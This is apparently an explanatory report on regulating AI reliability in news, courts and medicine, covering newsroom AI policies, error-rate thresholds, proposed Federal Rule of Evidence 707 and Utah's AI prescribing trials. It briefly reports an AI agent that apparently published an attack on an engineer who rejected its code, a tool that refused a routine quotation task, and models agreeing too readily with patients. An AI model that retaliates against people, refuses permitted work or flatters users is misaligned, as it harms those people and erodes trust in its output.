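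The Japanese newspaper Asahi Shimbun adopted guidelines on November 1, 2026, that sort AI use into assisting, organizing and generating. It will explain to readers when generation plays a large part in a story, according to Media Innovation's *朝日新聞、取材・報道でのAI利用指針を策定 生成関与時は読者に説明* (2026). This implies that the paper may publish some AI-generated text, but it will not publish images or video that its reporters make with AI. Media Innovation, a trade site, lists the author of its article as "AIbot," so AI apparently wrote the article.

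The most persuasive case for AI drafts is for stories that nobody would otherwise write. Eileen O'Reilly, who oversees standards at the news company Axios, told CJR that too few reporters cover city councils and school boards. She would like AI to transcribe and summarize their meetings so that reporters can see what to follow up. The summaries themselves would not be published, because Axios does not publish AI-written text.

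Suppose a local paper went further and published the summaries. An editor who had not attended a three-hour meeting could quickly check a reported vote against the transcript, but would have to read the whole transcript to find out whether the summary had left out a more important vote. Full human review is therefore realistic for company results, but for a long meeting it may cost almost as much as sending a reporter. A paper that cannot afford to send a reporter probably cannot afford the review either, and would have to decide whether a partly checked summary is better for its readers than no story.

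Some AI text reaches readers without review. Poynter's *Template for a public newsroom generative AI policy* (2025), from a journalism training institute, allows chatbot responses without prior human review if the tool has clear safeguards, is trained on verified material and is regularly monitored. An editor could hardly approve each answer, because the chatbot writes it when the reader asks. Schori says that Aftonbladet's chatbot has answered seven or eight million questions without prompting a single email. This suggests that readers tolerate the chatbot, but it is weak evidence that the answers are accurate. Comparing chatbots' answers with the original reporting is a better test of accuracy.

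### Three failures and the checks that were missing

On February 13, 2026, the technology site Ars Technica published a story about Scott Shambaugh, an engineer who had rejected code from an AI agent, which then apparently published an article attacking him. Shambaugh pointed out that he had never said the words Ars attributed to him, and the site withdrew the story two days later.

One of its two authors, Benj Edwards, took full responsibility. He wrote that he had been working in bed with a fever and had tried to extract exact quotations from Shambaugh's blog with an experimental AI tool. The tool refused because the blog post mentioned harassment, so Edwards pasted the text into ChatGPT to find out why. He ended up with a paraphrase of Shambaugh's words and did not check the quotations against the post. Ars fired him, according to TheWrap's *Ars Technica Fires Reporter Over AI-Generated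 Quotes* (2026).

Checking the quotations would have taken about a minute, since anyone could open the blog post and search for each one. Ars already had a written AI policy. Its editor-in-chief, Ken Fisher, called the episode "a serious failure of our standards" in a note quoted in 404 Media's *Ars Technica Pulls Article With AI Fabricated Quotes About AI Generated Article*. He added that the story had broken the site's rule requiring clear labels on AI-generated material. But a label would not have solved the problem, because Shambaugh never said the words attributed to him.

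A ban on AI-written articles did not prevent fabricated quotations either. Harrison Dupré reports in *Ars Technica Fires Reporter After AI Controversy Involving Fabricated Quotes* that Edwards insisted he and his co-author had written the text themselves and that company policy forbade AI-generated articles. If that is right, they followed the ban, but the site still published fabrications because the error entered during research. Newsrooms that ban AI copy but allow AI for background tasks therefore still need someone to compare every quotation with its source. Fisher said a review of recent work had found no other problems, and Ars promised a public guide to how it uses AI.

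A Wisconsin State Journal reporter's story about a local development included a business, its owner and a quotation that AI had invented. The newspaper fired the reporter, according to CJR. An editor who looked up the business or asked for the owner's phone number would probably have caught the error, and firing the reporter does not ensure that an editor will check the next story. In the Center for Journalism Ethics' *As AI changes the media landscape, how can local news keep pace?*, the scholar Tomás Dodds discusses what appears to be the same case. He accepts that journalists should know the basics, but points out that this one worked for an organization with no clear guidelines and no training in AI. Judges have faced a similar choice between penalizing a junior lawyer and penalizing the firm.

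The third failure involved text that newspapers had bought. In May 2025 the Chicago Sun-Times and The Philadelphia Inquirer carried a summer supplement that recommended 15 books, ten of which were invented titles credited to real, well-known authors. A freelancer had used AI to prepare the list and had not checked it. King Features, a company that sells articles to newspapers, supplied the supplement. A search of any library catalog would have exposed the fake titles, but each company apparently relied on its supplier to have checked them. A policy that covers only a newspaper's own staff would not prevent this. The Guardian's code also applies to freelancers and other outside contributors, but someone still has to check their work.

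All three failures involved fabrication. Published corrections probably understate misrepresentation, because readers are less likely to notice it.

### Press regulation and the EU's disclosure rule

The Independent Press Standards Organisation (IPSO) regulates most national and regional newspapers in the UK. Its standards policy officer, Steigenberger, writes in *Does AI-generated content change editorial standards?* that its Editors' Code applies to all published content, "whatever tools are used in its creation." The first clause of the code requires journalists to take care not to publish inaccurate, misleading or distorted information, including through misleading attribution. Newspapers must correct significant inaccuracies promptly and with due prominence. This clause readily covers an invented quotation, and IPSO does not have to prove where the quotation came from, an advantage shared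 by the Sixth Circuit's rule in *Whiting*.

The clause requires care, not perfect accuracy, so a newspaper that checked an AI summary sensibly but missed a mistake might still comply if it then published a correction. IPSO has authority only over newspapers that choose to join. The Guardian has not joined, although its own code copies the accuracy clause. Under the Guardian's own complaints system, its readers' editor decides whether it broke the rules, and readers can appeal to a review panel.

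Since August 2, 2026, Article 50 of the European Union's AI Act has required organizations to disclose AI-generated text that they publish to inform people about matters of public interest. Text is exempt if it has undergone human review or editorial control and a person or organization holds editorial responsibility for it. *From guidelines to architecture*, an article from the Reuters Institute, a journalism research center at Oxford, quotes both the duty and the exemption.

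Publishers can therefore choose between a label and a verification duty. The law requires a label if a newspaper's system automatically publishes an AI-written report on a new tax, but not if an editor reviews the report and the newspaper takes responsibility for it. This choice is sensible if review makes the report more reliable. But the wording the institute quotes does not specify how careful the review must be, and a publisher that wants to avoid a label has an incentive to call a quick glance a review. Newsrooms may also set stricter rules for themselves. The Guardian tells readers about significant AI use even though a senior editor has approved it.

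Veronika Macurova Krizova, who is responsible for AI policy at Czech Television, took part in the working groups for the EU's code of practice on labeling AI content. She doubts the exemption will work well in practice. "It is very easy not to open the citation snippets," she told the institute. An editor who skips them can honestly say they read the story, but not that they verified it.

### Can editors keep up?

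For the same article, Ramaa Sharma interviewed 20 newsroom leaders, experts and academics from 13 countries. Almost all the newsrooms she spoke to still regarded human oversight as their main protection against AI errors, but several people said it was under strain. Sannuta Raghu, who leads work on AI products at the Indian news site Scroll, said staff now examine AI-assisted text "with this fine-tooth comb," although they would once have been comfortable publishing similar material. The extra work has tired them so much that Scroll limits how much AI-assisted output it asks them to review.

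Annika Ruoranen, formerly responsible for AI policy at the Finnish broadcaster YLE, worried about middle managers. They already oversee the daily news and the quality of stories, and she had to ask them to oversee AI too. Checking therefore tends to fall to people who have little time for it.

Twenty interviews can show what troubles people in the industry, but not how many errors editors miss or how common the fatigue is. Sharma chose people who think about AI for a living, and newsrooms with no AI policy may have different problems. Still, Scroll's limit is a sensible response. If an editor can carefully check ten drafts a day and a tool produces forty, the newsroom should not publish the other thirty. Managers may be tempted to publish them anyway. In a survey of 448 newsrooms cited by the Reuters Institute, the most common measure of success with AI was efficiency, with 42% reporting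 time saved. An hour spent verifying a draft reduces the time saved, so the tool seems less successful by that measure.

Making each check faster could ease the strain. Raghu has developed a system called News Atom that attaches information to every sentence of a story, including the sentence's origin and attribution. An editor could go straight to the source of a doubtful sentence, but would still have to read the relevant passage to catch a misrepresentation.

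Some newsrooms also test the system that produces the text. Factchequeado, which serves Spanish speakers in the United States, runs a chatbot that answers from selected official sources and its own journalism. Its contract with the supplier includes regular automated tests, and its staff also evaluate the chatbot every two weeks. James Fletcher, who leads the BBC's work on responsible AI, says such testing can find patterns like the overuse of male pronouns in translations, which nobody can detect from a single article but which may be obvious across 10,000.

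## Error-rate thresholds: how a numerical standard would work

An error-rate threshold would allow people to use a system only if its error rate, measured on thousands of test cases, fell below a set limit. An editor, doctor or lawyer can't measure that rate by checking one output at a time. A court might allow a research tool if fewer than one in 1,000 of its citations is false. A health department might let a chatbot renew prescriptions if it makes a dangerous mistake in fewer than one case in 10,000.

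### The case for a number

A published number gives developers a clear target, and anyone with access to the system can repeat the test. By contrast, nobody outside a law firm or newsroom knows how carefully its staff check what they sign. Jeffrey Fazio, a lawyer developing a legal AI platform, argued in a comment to the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026), which drafts rules for the US federal courts, that companies will keep competing on speed and convenience unless there are reliability requirements. Fazio would profit from such requirements, but his argument is plausible because buyers can see at once how fast a tool is and may not discover its errors for months.

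The same threshold can also apply to people and machines. If a state tolerates a certain rate of serious mistakes from nurses on a telephone health line, it needs a reason to demand a lower rate from a chatbot that does the same job. A chatbot that performed as well as a profession's members could give advice, but would lose permission if it got worse. New York's S7263, in its original form, would not have allowed such a chatbot to give advice.

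The best-known argument of this kind concerns self-driving cars. *The Enemy of Good* (2017), by Nidhi Kalra and David Groves of the research organization RAND, compared two policies. One allowed self-driving cars once they were 10% safer than the average human driver, and the other waited until they were 75% or 90% safer. The earlier start saved more lives in nearly all the futures modeled, because human drivers would keep causing fatal crashes during the wait. Over several decades, the difference could reach hundreds of thousands of lives.

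Similarly, a tenant who cannot afford a lawyer may be much better off with a chatbot that gets 2% of filing deadlines wrong than with a guess. But the analogy with self-driving cars is limited, because false statements are harder to count than fatal crashes. Everyone agrees on what a fatal crash is, the police record nearly all of them, and miles driven provide a natural denominator, while most false statements go unrecorded. A self-driving car also replaces a driver on a particular trip, whereas a chatbot might replace a doctor for one patient and advise another who would otherwise see no one, so the same error rate could harm the first patient and help the second.

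### When should a system decline to answer?

A threshold can govern a single answer as well as a whole system. Kalai and colleagues proposed in 2025 that test designers tell a model to answer only if its confidence is above a stated level, t. A right answer earns 1 point, a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points, and "I don't know" earns 0. If the model has a probability p of being right, its expected score for answering is:

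p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

This is above zero only when p is greater than t, so to score well, a model should answer in exactly those cases.

With t = 0.75, a wrong answer loses 3 points. (The paper prints 2, apparently by mistake.) If a model has 80% confidence in its answer, its expected score is 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2 points, so it should answer. With t = 0.9, a wrong answer loses 9 points, and the same model's expected score is 0.8 − 0.2 × 9 = −1 point, so it should respond "I don't know". With 95% confidence, its expected score would be 0.5 points, and it should answer.

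The right confidence threshold, t, depends on how much harm a mistake does. If a wrong answer does c times as much harm as a right answer does good, the model should answer only when its confidence is above c/(c + 1). If a wrong drug dose does 99 times as much harm as a right one does good, the model should be more than 99% sure before answering. Kalai and colleagues agree that penalties would ideally reflect real harm, but consider this impractical because the harm depends on the question, the application and the user. They would accept a somewhat arbitrary t if the instructions state it, much as some national exams state their penalty for wrong answers. A regulator has an easier task than the designer of a general test because it could choose t for a single use, such as calculating filing deadlines.

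The rule works only if the model's confidence is accurate. Suppose a model is 95% confident but right only 70% of the time. With t = 0.9 it would answer, and lose 2 points per question on average. Kalai and colleagues reprint OpenAI's data on GPT-4, an older model. Its confidence on multiple-choice questions closely matched its accuracy after pretraining, but less closely after later training. A regulator would therefore have to grade the answers rather than rely on the model's own estimate.

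A model's error rate depends on how hard the questions are as well as on how confident it must be before answering. A model with accurate confidence that answers only when it is more than 90% sure might get nearly a tenth of its answers wrong if most questions are hard, or one in a hundred if most are easy. It could also meet almost any limit on errors by refusing nearly every question. A useful error-rate threshold therefore needs a minimum share of questions answered as well as a maximum share answered wrongly.

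### From citations to briefs

Whether a standard measures errors per citation or per brief can matter more than the number it sets. If briefs each contain 20 citations and errors are independent, a legal tool that gets 1% of citations wrong puts at least one false citation in 18% of briefs. At 0.1%, the share falls to about 2%. To keep it below 1%, the tool could get only about one citation in 2,000 wrong.

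Real errors often cluster, which reduces the number of briefs they affect. At a 1% error rate, 1,000 briefs with 20 citations each contain about 200 false citations. If the errors were independent, about 180 briefs would contain at least one. If each failed search produced four false citations in the same brief, only 50 would. The error rate per citation is the same in both cases, but judges would receive more than three times as many flawed briefs if the errors were independent. A rule could account for this by limiting both the share of citations that are false and the share of briefs that contain any false citations.

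Omissions are harder to count because they have no obvious denominator. To measure what a hospital summary leaves out, graders first need a list of what it should contain, and two doctors may write different lists. But leaving omissions out of the count would be worse, because a developer could then lower the error rate by making the summaries shorter and vaguer. Failing to mention a patient's allergy would not count as an error.

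### How many test cases are enough?

A system can pass a short test by luck. If its true error rate is p, the chance of no errors in n independent cases is (1 − p)ⁿ. That chance is 5% when p is roughly 3/n, so a tester who finds no errors in n cases can say with 95% confidence only that the true rate is below about 3/n. After 250 cases without an error, the true rate could still be as high as about 1.2%.

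The number of cases grows quickly as the limit gets stricter, and a single error during the test raises it by more than half.

| Highest error rate allowed | Cases needed if none is wrong | Cases needed if one is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | About 300 | About 470 |
| 1 in 1,000 | About 3,000 | About 4,700 |
| 1 in 10,000 | About 30,000 | About 47,000 |

If a doctor needs five minutes to grade each case, 30,000 cases take 2,500 hours, which is more than a year of full-time work. Kalra and Susan Paddock made the same calculation for cars in another RAND report, *Driving to Safety* (2016). To show with 95% confidence that self-driving cars cause no more deaths per mile than human drivers, a company would have to drive them about 275 million miles without a death.

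Short tests are also unfair to good systems. Suppose a regulator wants an error rate below 1.2% and requires a system to complete 250 cases without an error. A system with a true error rate of 0.5% easily meets the standard but has only a 29% chance of passing. The regulator could make the test fairer by using more cases and allowing a few errors.

An unreliable system can pass if its developer keeps trying. A system with a true error rate of 1.2% has about a 5% chance of passing the 250-case test. If the developer tests 20 equally unreliable versions, there is a 64% chance that at least one passes, and the developer could submit only that result. The regulator would need to know about every attempt and keep the questions secret so that nobody could train a model on them.

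Automatic grading could make large tests affordable, but it introduces errors. Kalai and colleagues note that language models used as graders sometimes mark a wrong answer as correct. False alarms are also a problem when the error rate being measured is very low. If a grader wrongly flags one good answer in 1,000, it will flag about 30 in a test of 30,000, while a system at the limit of 1 in 10,000 would make only three real errors. A person would have to review every flagged answer and a sample of the others to check for missed errors.

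An average error rate can also hide a group for whom the system works badly. In its comment *Proposed Rule 707 Machine Generated Evidence* (2026), the American Association for Justice, an organization of plaintiffs' lawyers, cites federal tests of face recognition in which the rate of false matches was often more than 100 times higher for the group with the worst results than for the group with the best. A language model might likewise do well on questions in English and badly on questions in Somali. To show that the error rate was below 1% for each of ten groups, a regulator would need about 300 cases without an error from each group.

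### Doctronic's 500 cases

Doctronic, a company whose AI system renews prescriptions in a Utah trial, told the state that its treatment plans had matched doctors' plans in 99.2% of 500 urgent-care cases, or all but four. If the cases were a random sample, the true mismatch rate could, with 95% confidence, be as high as almost 2%. The result is good, but it could not show that the rate is as low as one in 1,000, let alone one in 10,000.

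Such a test also counts a mistake as a success when the doctor and the AI both make it. Suppose, for illustration, that the doctors were wrong in 25 of the 500 cases. If the AI was right and the doctor wrong in all four mismatches, the AI was wrong in 21 cases. If the doctor was right in all four, the AI was wrong in 29. The AI's error rate would then be between 4.2% and 5.8%, even though its plans matched the doctors' 99.2% of the time.

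A mismatch between the AI's plan and the doctor's isn't necessarily an error, since two good doctors may choose different antibiotics for the same infection. A doctor who had seen the AI's plan before writing their own might also have agreed with it too readily. A stronger test would have independent doctors judge both plans without knowing which was the AI's, or follow the patients to see how they did.

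The figure also describes a different task. In urgent care, the system has to decide what is wrong with a patient, but for a renewal it mainly has to decide whether an existing drug is still safe. Renewals may well be easier, but the urgent-care result doesn't measure how often the system would miss a new pregnancy or a failing kidney in someone who has taken the same drug for years.

### Serious errors and changing models

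A threshold that counts all errors equally could favor the more dangerous system. Suppose one tool makes 20 harmless errors in 1,000 hospital notes, and another makes one harmless error and one tenfold overdose. A regulator could weight each error by severity. If a harmless error counts as 1 and the overdose as 500, the tools score 20 and 501. If the overdose counts as 10, the second tool scores 11 and looks better than the first. The result depends on the weights, which no test can determine because they are judgments about how much worse one harm is than another.

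Separate limits for minor and dangerous errors would prevent accuracy on small details, such as the spelling of names, from offsetting a dangerous error, such as an overdose. But dangerous errors are rare, so testing against a strict limit on them requires the largest samples. Testers could find these errors more efficiently by choosing risky cases, such as patients with several allergies, but the results wouldn't show how often the errors occur among ordinary patients.

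A measured error rate applies to one version of a model, with specific instructions and a specific collection of documents. A company can change any of these overnight, and the old rate may then no longer hold. Even without a deliberate change, a system can give inconsistent results. In *Matter of Weber* (2024), an expert witness had used Microsoft Copilot to check a damages calculation but couldn't remember his prompt. According to the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules, the New York court got a different figure each time it entered the same question into Copilot.

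A regulator could require the company to freeze the tested version, but the company could not then fix known faults. Retesting every update on 30,000 cases would be very slow. A reasonable compromise is to run a smaller test after each change and monitor the system in use. If an update raised the error rate from 0.1% to 2%, a test of 250 cases would almost certainly include at least one error. The same test would be nearly useless for detecting a rise from 0.1% to 0.2%, even though that rise would double the number of people harmed.

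### The European Union's "appropriate" accuracy

The EU's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to have an "appropriate" level of accuracy and to perform consistently throughout their life (Article 15), but it doesn't set a numerical threshold. Companies must state the level of accuracy, and the metrics they used, in the instructions that come with the system.

The EU AI Act's list of high-risk uses includes software that marks students' work and software that helps judges research or interpret the law, but not a lawyer's own research tool or a newsroom's chatbot. Many medical AI systems were also high-risk under the act as passed in 2024, because EU product safety law already required an outside body to assess them.

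Legislators have good reason not to set a single figure in a law that covers both exam marking and medical devices, because a rate appropriate for one would be absurd for the other, and any fixed figure would soon be out of date. But a company can apparently declare its figure in a unit that flatters its product, such as the share of individual claims that are correct. For most uses on the high-risk list, the company also assesses its own system before selling it. The declared figure would still help a school or court compare two products if both companies measured the same thing.

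The EU AI Act requires the European Commission to encourage common benchmarks and measurement methods. European standards bodies have been slow to produce the technical standards that companies are supposed to follow, which was one of the Commission's reasons for proposing a delay. The accuracy requirement was due to apply to the uses listed in the act in August 2026 and to AI in regulated products a year later. An amendment moved those dates to December 2, 2027, and August 2, 2028, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

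Under the act, a "substantial modification" to a system can trigger a new assessment. The company can avoid a new assessment by describing planned changes in the original one. This is a sensible way to handle routine updates, although a developer may not be able to predict how retraining a language model will affect its answers.

### Proposed Rule 707

A proposed US evidence rule came close to requiring a measured error rate for AI output used in federal trials. Expert testimony must already satisfy Rule 702, which requires it to help the judge or jury, rest on sufficient facts or data, and use reliable principles and methods that are reliably applied to the case. Judges often consider a method's known or potential error rate, a factor the Supreme Court listed in *Daubert v. Merrell Dow* (1993), but no rule sets a maximum.

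Rule 702 also covers AI that an expert relies on, but it doesn't clearly apply when a party offers the AI's output without an expert. *Machine-Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules*, a commentary by the law firm Proskauer, gives the example of a malpractice case in which an AI diagnostic report concludes that a doctor missed a diagnosis. A person offering that opinion would have to show that their method was reliable.

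Rule 707 would require the same of the AI report. The committee published a first version for comment in August 2025 and revised it in May 2026.

| | Published text | Revised text |
|---|---|---|
| What it covers | "Machine-generated evidence" that a party offers without an expert, if Rule 702 would apply to a witness who said the same thing | The same, but only if the evidence is "a product of artificial intelligence" |
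| What a party must show | The four requirements of Rule 702 | The same four requirements, written out in full |
| Must an expert explain the system? | Not stated | Ordinarily yes, but in "exceptional circumstances" the court may accept other proof |
| What is exempt | "Simple scientific instruments" | Facts that a judge can accept without proof because nobody could reasonably dispute them |
| Warning to the other side | Not stated | Reasonable notice |

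The revised draft comes closest to a threshold in its explanatory note (Furman 2026, *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules*). The note says that courts should usually exclude a machine-learning system's result if nobody can explain how the system reached it. But a party could overcome this objection by having an expert describe how the developer trained the system and by producing validation studies that show "a low rate of error," so measured performance could partly take the place of an explanation. The note doesn't say how low the rate must be, but it does raise the questions of whether the tests resembled the case at hand, whether anyone independent of the developer had evaluated the system, and whether the output can be reproduced.

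A single threshold would be hard to set because the same error rate can mean different things in different cases. Suppose a face-recognition system wrongly matches one innocent person in 1,000. If the police compare a photograph with one suspect, a match is strong evidence. If they search a database of 50,000 people, they can expect about 50 false matches even when the culprit isn't in it. A judge needs to know how the police used the system as well as its error rate.

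The American Bar Association considers Rule 707 redundant because the existing rules on expert testimony already cover sophisticated computer analysis, according to *Federal Rules Committee Still Reviewing AI Expert Witnesses*, an article from LexVisio, a directory of expert witnesses. The Justice Department also opposed the rule, writing that it was "likely to create problems where few problems currently exist" (Law360, *Key Details To Know As Judiciary Rules Face Decisive Votes*, 2026).

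Another criticism was that the rule would make it easier to use AI evidence without an expert. Andrea Roth, a law professor at Berkeley, replied that "the status quo already allows this." *United States v. Gafford*, a 2025 appeal about stolen mail, supports Roth's view. A woman had put an Apple AirTag, a small tracking device, in an envelope and followed it to the defendant's home. She couldn't explain how the device worked, but the court accepted her evidence after she described a successful trial run. One successful run provides very little information about an error rate, although the device in this case was familiar.

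The court in *Gafford* applied Rule 901(b)(9), which concerns evidence that a process or system "produces an accurate result." Despite that wording, the rule is part of the law on authenticity, so a party needs only enough evidence for a jury to find that the item is what the party says it is. Under Rule 707, the judge would have to decide whether the system was more likely than not reliable.

Existing law sometimes keeps weak evidence out. In *United States v. Gogic*, a drug-trafficking case, prosecutors offered spreadsheets of decrypted messages that the defendant said AI had probably helped to create. The judge refused to admit them without better evidence of their origins and accuracy. *On the Potential Abrogation of Federal Rule of Evidence 901(b)(9)*, an essay in the Texas Law Review, identified 19 federal opinions since 2020 that discussed authentication under that rule. In seven,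 the court excluded the evidence or found that it should have been excluded. So few opinions may mean that the problem is rare, or that lawyers seldom challenge machine output. The Bar Association is right that many judges can manage without Rule 707, but a defendant's protection then depends on the judge's willingness to extend a rule written for another purpose.

The American Association for Justice objected that the rule's term "machine-generated" could include surveillance video, phone location data and electronic medical records, which courts routinely accept. It predicted side disputes and hearings over the reliability of ordinary technology, and asked the committee to pause and redraft. Daniel Capra, the law professor who drafts the committee's proposals, answered that the rule covers only output equivalent to an expert's opinion, so a dashcam video would not count. Roth suggested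 the phrase "computer-generated conclusions," which would have made that limit explicit. The committee chose "artificial intelligence" instead and borrowed a broad definition from a 2020 statute.

The association also raised a harder objection, which better wording would not solve. It asked how anyone can show that a system's principles and methods are reliable if even its developers cannot explain how it works. Supporters of thresholds would answer that a good record on representative cases is evidence of reliability even without an explanation. People accept many medicines on this basis. But a drug trial measures results across many patients, whereas a jury has to decide whether one particular output is right.

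The American Civil Liberties Union supported the rule but wanted to require an expert in every case. It argued that nobody can cross-examine a document, and that the company selling a tool to the police often writes the document attesting to its reliability. *Suggested Topics and Questions for Consideration by the Advisory Committee*, from Lawyers for Civil Justice (LCJ), a coalition of corporations and large law firms, raises a similar concern that even if AI evidence passes an admissibility test, the other side may have no witness to question about it at trial. The committee's note suggests that judges warn jurors not to assume that evidence is reliable simply because a machine produced it.

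But experts are expensive, and some critics told the committee that the rule would favor parties with money. Public validation studies could reduce the cost, since one good study might serve many cases involving the same version of a system. Dorothy Haraminac, a forensic practitioner, wanted the rule itself to say that parties should ordinarily provide error rates and known limitations. Such disclosure is probably the most practical way to bring numbers into court, because judges could compare systems without agreeing on a universal limit.

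### Why the committee did not go ahead

The committee received 59 comments. Three supported the published rule without reservation, 27 supported it with changes, and 27 opposed it. On May 7, 2026, the committee decided not to advance the published rule. According to Furman, the judge who chairs the committee, members preferred the revised draft but agreed they would have to publish it for comment again. They chose to consult specialists first, at a conference during their autumn meeting on October 15.

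The rule's future now looks doubtful. Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* describes officials as "inching toward mothballing" the project amid concerns about burdens on lawyers, the slow pace of rulemaking and the definition of AI. Even if the committee revives the rule, it could not take effect before December 2029, according to the Texas Law Review essay. Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) suggests that the delay may at least show whether the problem is big enough to need a rule. Meanwhile, the delay harms people whose cases involve unreliable AI evidence, and they may never learn that it was unreliable.

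Jeffrey Bellin, a law professor at Vanderbilt, proposes extending the definition of hearsay to statements by AI, rather than starting with error rates. In an abstract reproduced in Legal Theory Blog's *Bellin on Evidence Law's AI Problem* (2026), he points out that no rule squarely prevents a police officer from testifying that ChatGPT identified the defendant as the culprit. If a person outside the courtroom had told the officer the same thing, the judge would normally exclude the testimony as hearsay. The committee had thought hearsay law a poor fit because its usual remedy is to bring the speaker to court for cross-examination, and nobody can cross-examine a program.

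Bellin replies that hearsay law is well suited to sorting good AI evidence from bad. It already has many exceptions for statements courts have reason to trust, such as routine business records. Under this approach, a judge could exclude ChatGPT's accusation without anyone measuring how often ChatGPT is wrong about crimes. But output from a system with an excellent test record would also be excluded unless the party offering it found an exception that fits.

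## Licensing: supervised trials and permission to practise

A system that does well on a fixed set of test cases may still fail when patients give vague answers or when a clinic starts using it for something new. Supporters of licensing would therefore keep testing and supervising a system once it is in use, as hospitals do with young doctors. Two groups of American researchers have proposed national schemes of this kind, and Utah has tried a similar approach, letting a few companies' AI systems prescribe drugs.

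### The case for licensing a model like a doctor

*Software as a Medical Practitioner* (Bressman, Shachar and Stern, 2025) reports that by late 2025 the FDA had cleared more than 1,000 AI tools as medical devices, most of them for narrow tasks. If a tool only looks for lung lesions, a tester can give it several thousand scans and count its mistakes. A general-purpose language model might interpret a blood test, suggest a dose and give advice about diet in one conversation, and nobody can test every combination. Responsibility is also harder to trace when several companies each built part of the system.

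Exams for doctors can't cover every patient they will meet either, so medicine also relies on supervised training, limits on what each professional may do, periodic renewal and discipline. Bressman and colleagues would apply all these checks to AI. Alon Bergman, Robert Wachter and Ezekiel Emanuel endorsed the idea in *A Licensure Framework for Autonomous Clinical AI* (2026), mainly for systems that plan and carry out tasks without human supervision. The table draws on accounts of both proposals from Penn LDI, a health policy institute at the University of Pennsylvania.

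| | Bressman and colleagues | Bergman and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Entry test | Technical tests of each skill the system will need | Scores at or above the median of recent human candidates on all three steps of the US medical licensing exam, plus any relevant specialty exams |
| Supervised practice | A pilot in an accredited health system, like a doctor's residency | A set number of patients, with clinicians reviewing the cases |
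| Limits | Approved functions, patients and degree of independence | A defined role in one setting, such as taking histories but not prescribing alone |
| After licensing | New tests every year; a board can order fixes, or suspend or revoke the license | Continued monitoring, and renewal every one or two years |
| Who is in charge | Ideally a new federal board, with roles for the FDA and state medical boards | A new federal office, whose certification would bind the states |

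Under Bressman and colleagues' scheme, liability depends on how independently the system works. If the system has only a restricted license or performs a high-risk function, the supervising clinician and the institution are liable. As it gains independence, which would happen first in low-risk work, liability moves to the developer. A hospital and its oncologist would be liable for a wrong chemotherapy dose that the system proposed and the oncologist approved, but the developer would be liable for a blood pressure prescription that the system wrongly renewed on its own. This is sensible, because nobody else had a chance to stop the wrong renewal. But the oncologist is still liable for mistakes they may not have had time to find.

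Bergman and colleagues also place substantial responsibility on the institution that deploys a system. Bergman told Penn LDI that hospitals must test systems on their own patients, and cited the Epic Sepsis Model, an earlier prediction tool, as proof that a vendor's good results may not hold elsewhere.

The two groups seem to disagree about exams. Bressman (2026) writes in *AI Prescribing Medications In Utah* that "Passing a board-style exam is no longer a meaningful benchmark," because a model can do very well on test questions and still invent facts or agree too readily with a patient. An exam tests a small sample of what a doctor needs to know, and examiners infer the rest. That inference is fairly safe for people, since someone who can answer hard questions about heart failure can almost certainly notice that a page is missing from a patient's chart. A language model may be able to answer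 the questions but fail to notice the missing page. Bergman's exam would keep out weak systems, but the supervised period would have to provide most of the evidence that a system is reliable.

A license for a model would also cover far more work than a license for a person, so a mistake that one doctor would repeat only with their own patients could occur in a thousand clinics on the same day. But a regulator could stop every copy at once by suspending the license. Updates are a harder problem, because with annual tests alone, a new version could go unchecked for up to a year.

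### Utah's contract with Doctronic

A 2024 Utah law lets the state's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy suspend particular rules for one company for a limited time, an arrangement known as a regulatory sandbox. In October 2025 the office and the state's licensing division signed a 12-month contract with Doctronic (*Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC*). Doctronic's AI system began renewing prescriptions in January 2026. Utah has not licensed the system or any other AI, but the contract works much like a provisional license, since it covers one defined task, relaxes supervision in stages, and allows the office to end the trial at any time.

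Doctronic may renew an existing prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days. It may not start a new drug, change a dose or renew a controlled substance. The original list had 192 drugs, including vitamin C, antidepressants, birth control pills and blood thinners. The state has since removed flecainide, which treats abnormal heart rhythms, and butalbital, an ingredient in a headache medicine.

A patient first proves their identity and photographs the pill bottle or label. The system checks a national prescription database for a more recent prescription, then asks about side effects, allergies, other drugs, new illnesses and laboratory tests. It applies clinical guidelines to the answers and either renews the drug or passes the case to a physician, which the office calls escalation. The patient can ask for a physician at any point, and a pharmacist who doubts a renewal can send it to a physician.

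The contract reduces physicians' involvement over three phases. The table compares it with Utah's later agreements with Legion Health, which renews psychiatric prescriptions, and Nolla Health, which treats acne. The Legion figures come from a summary by the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy. The Nolla figures come from the office's *Frequently Asked Questions* and Bruce (2026), *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*.

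| | Doctronic | Legion Health | Nolla Health |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physician approves each prescription first | First 250 patients | First 250 requests | First 100 patients |
| Physician reviews each one afterwards | Next 1,000 patients | Next 1,000 requests | Up to the 500th patient |
| Later checks | 5% to 10% of renewals each month | Random monthly samples | Weekly samples |
| Agreement with physicians needed to advance | No figure | Above 98%, then above 99% | At least 95% |

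Doctronic's contract uses agreement between the AI and the physician as a benchmark but doesn't specify how much agreement is required. Legion can have at most four disagreements in its first 250 requests, whereas Doctronic could have had 40 and still asked to move on. The office would have to approve the move, but neither the company nor the public could tell in advance what level of agreement it would accept.

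The office later changed the condition, so Doctronic now has to complete 250 prescriptions within a group of drugs before that group can advance. Under the original rule, 250 successful renewals of blood pressure pills could have let the system renew blood thinners without a physician's prior approval, although the two drugs have very different risks.

The contract requires Doctronic to have adequate "financial resources" and to cover any claims against the state, and it preserves patients' right to sue, but it has no insurance clause. The office now tells the public that its agreements require companies to carry malpractice insurance covering AI or to self-insure. Self-insurance would not help an injured patient much if a young company ran out of money.

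The office also points out that every renewal carries the name of a licensed physician, who is accountable for it. Under Doctronic's contract, however, the licensing division agreed not to enforce several professional conduct rules against physicians solely for being the named prescriber, provided they relied on the AI and did not deal with the patient directly. A patient could still sue the physician, but the name on the prescription provides less accountability than it appears to.

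### The first five months

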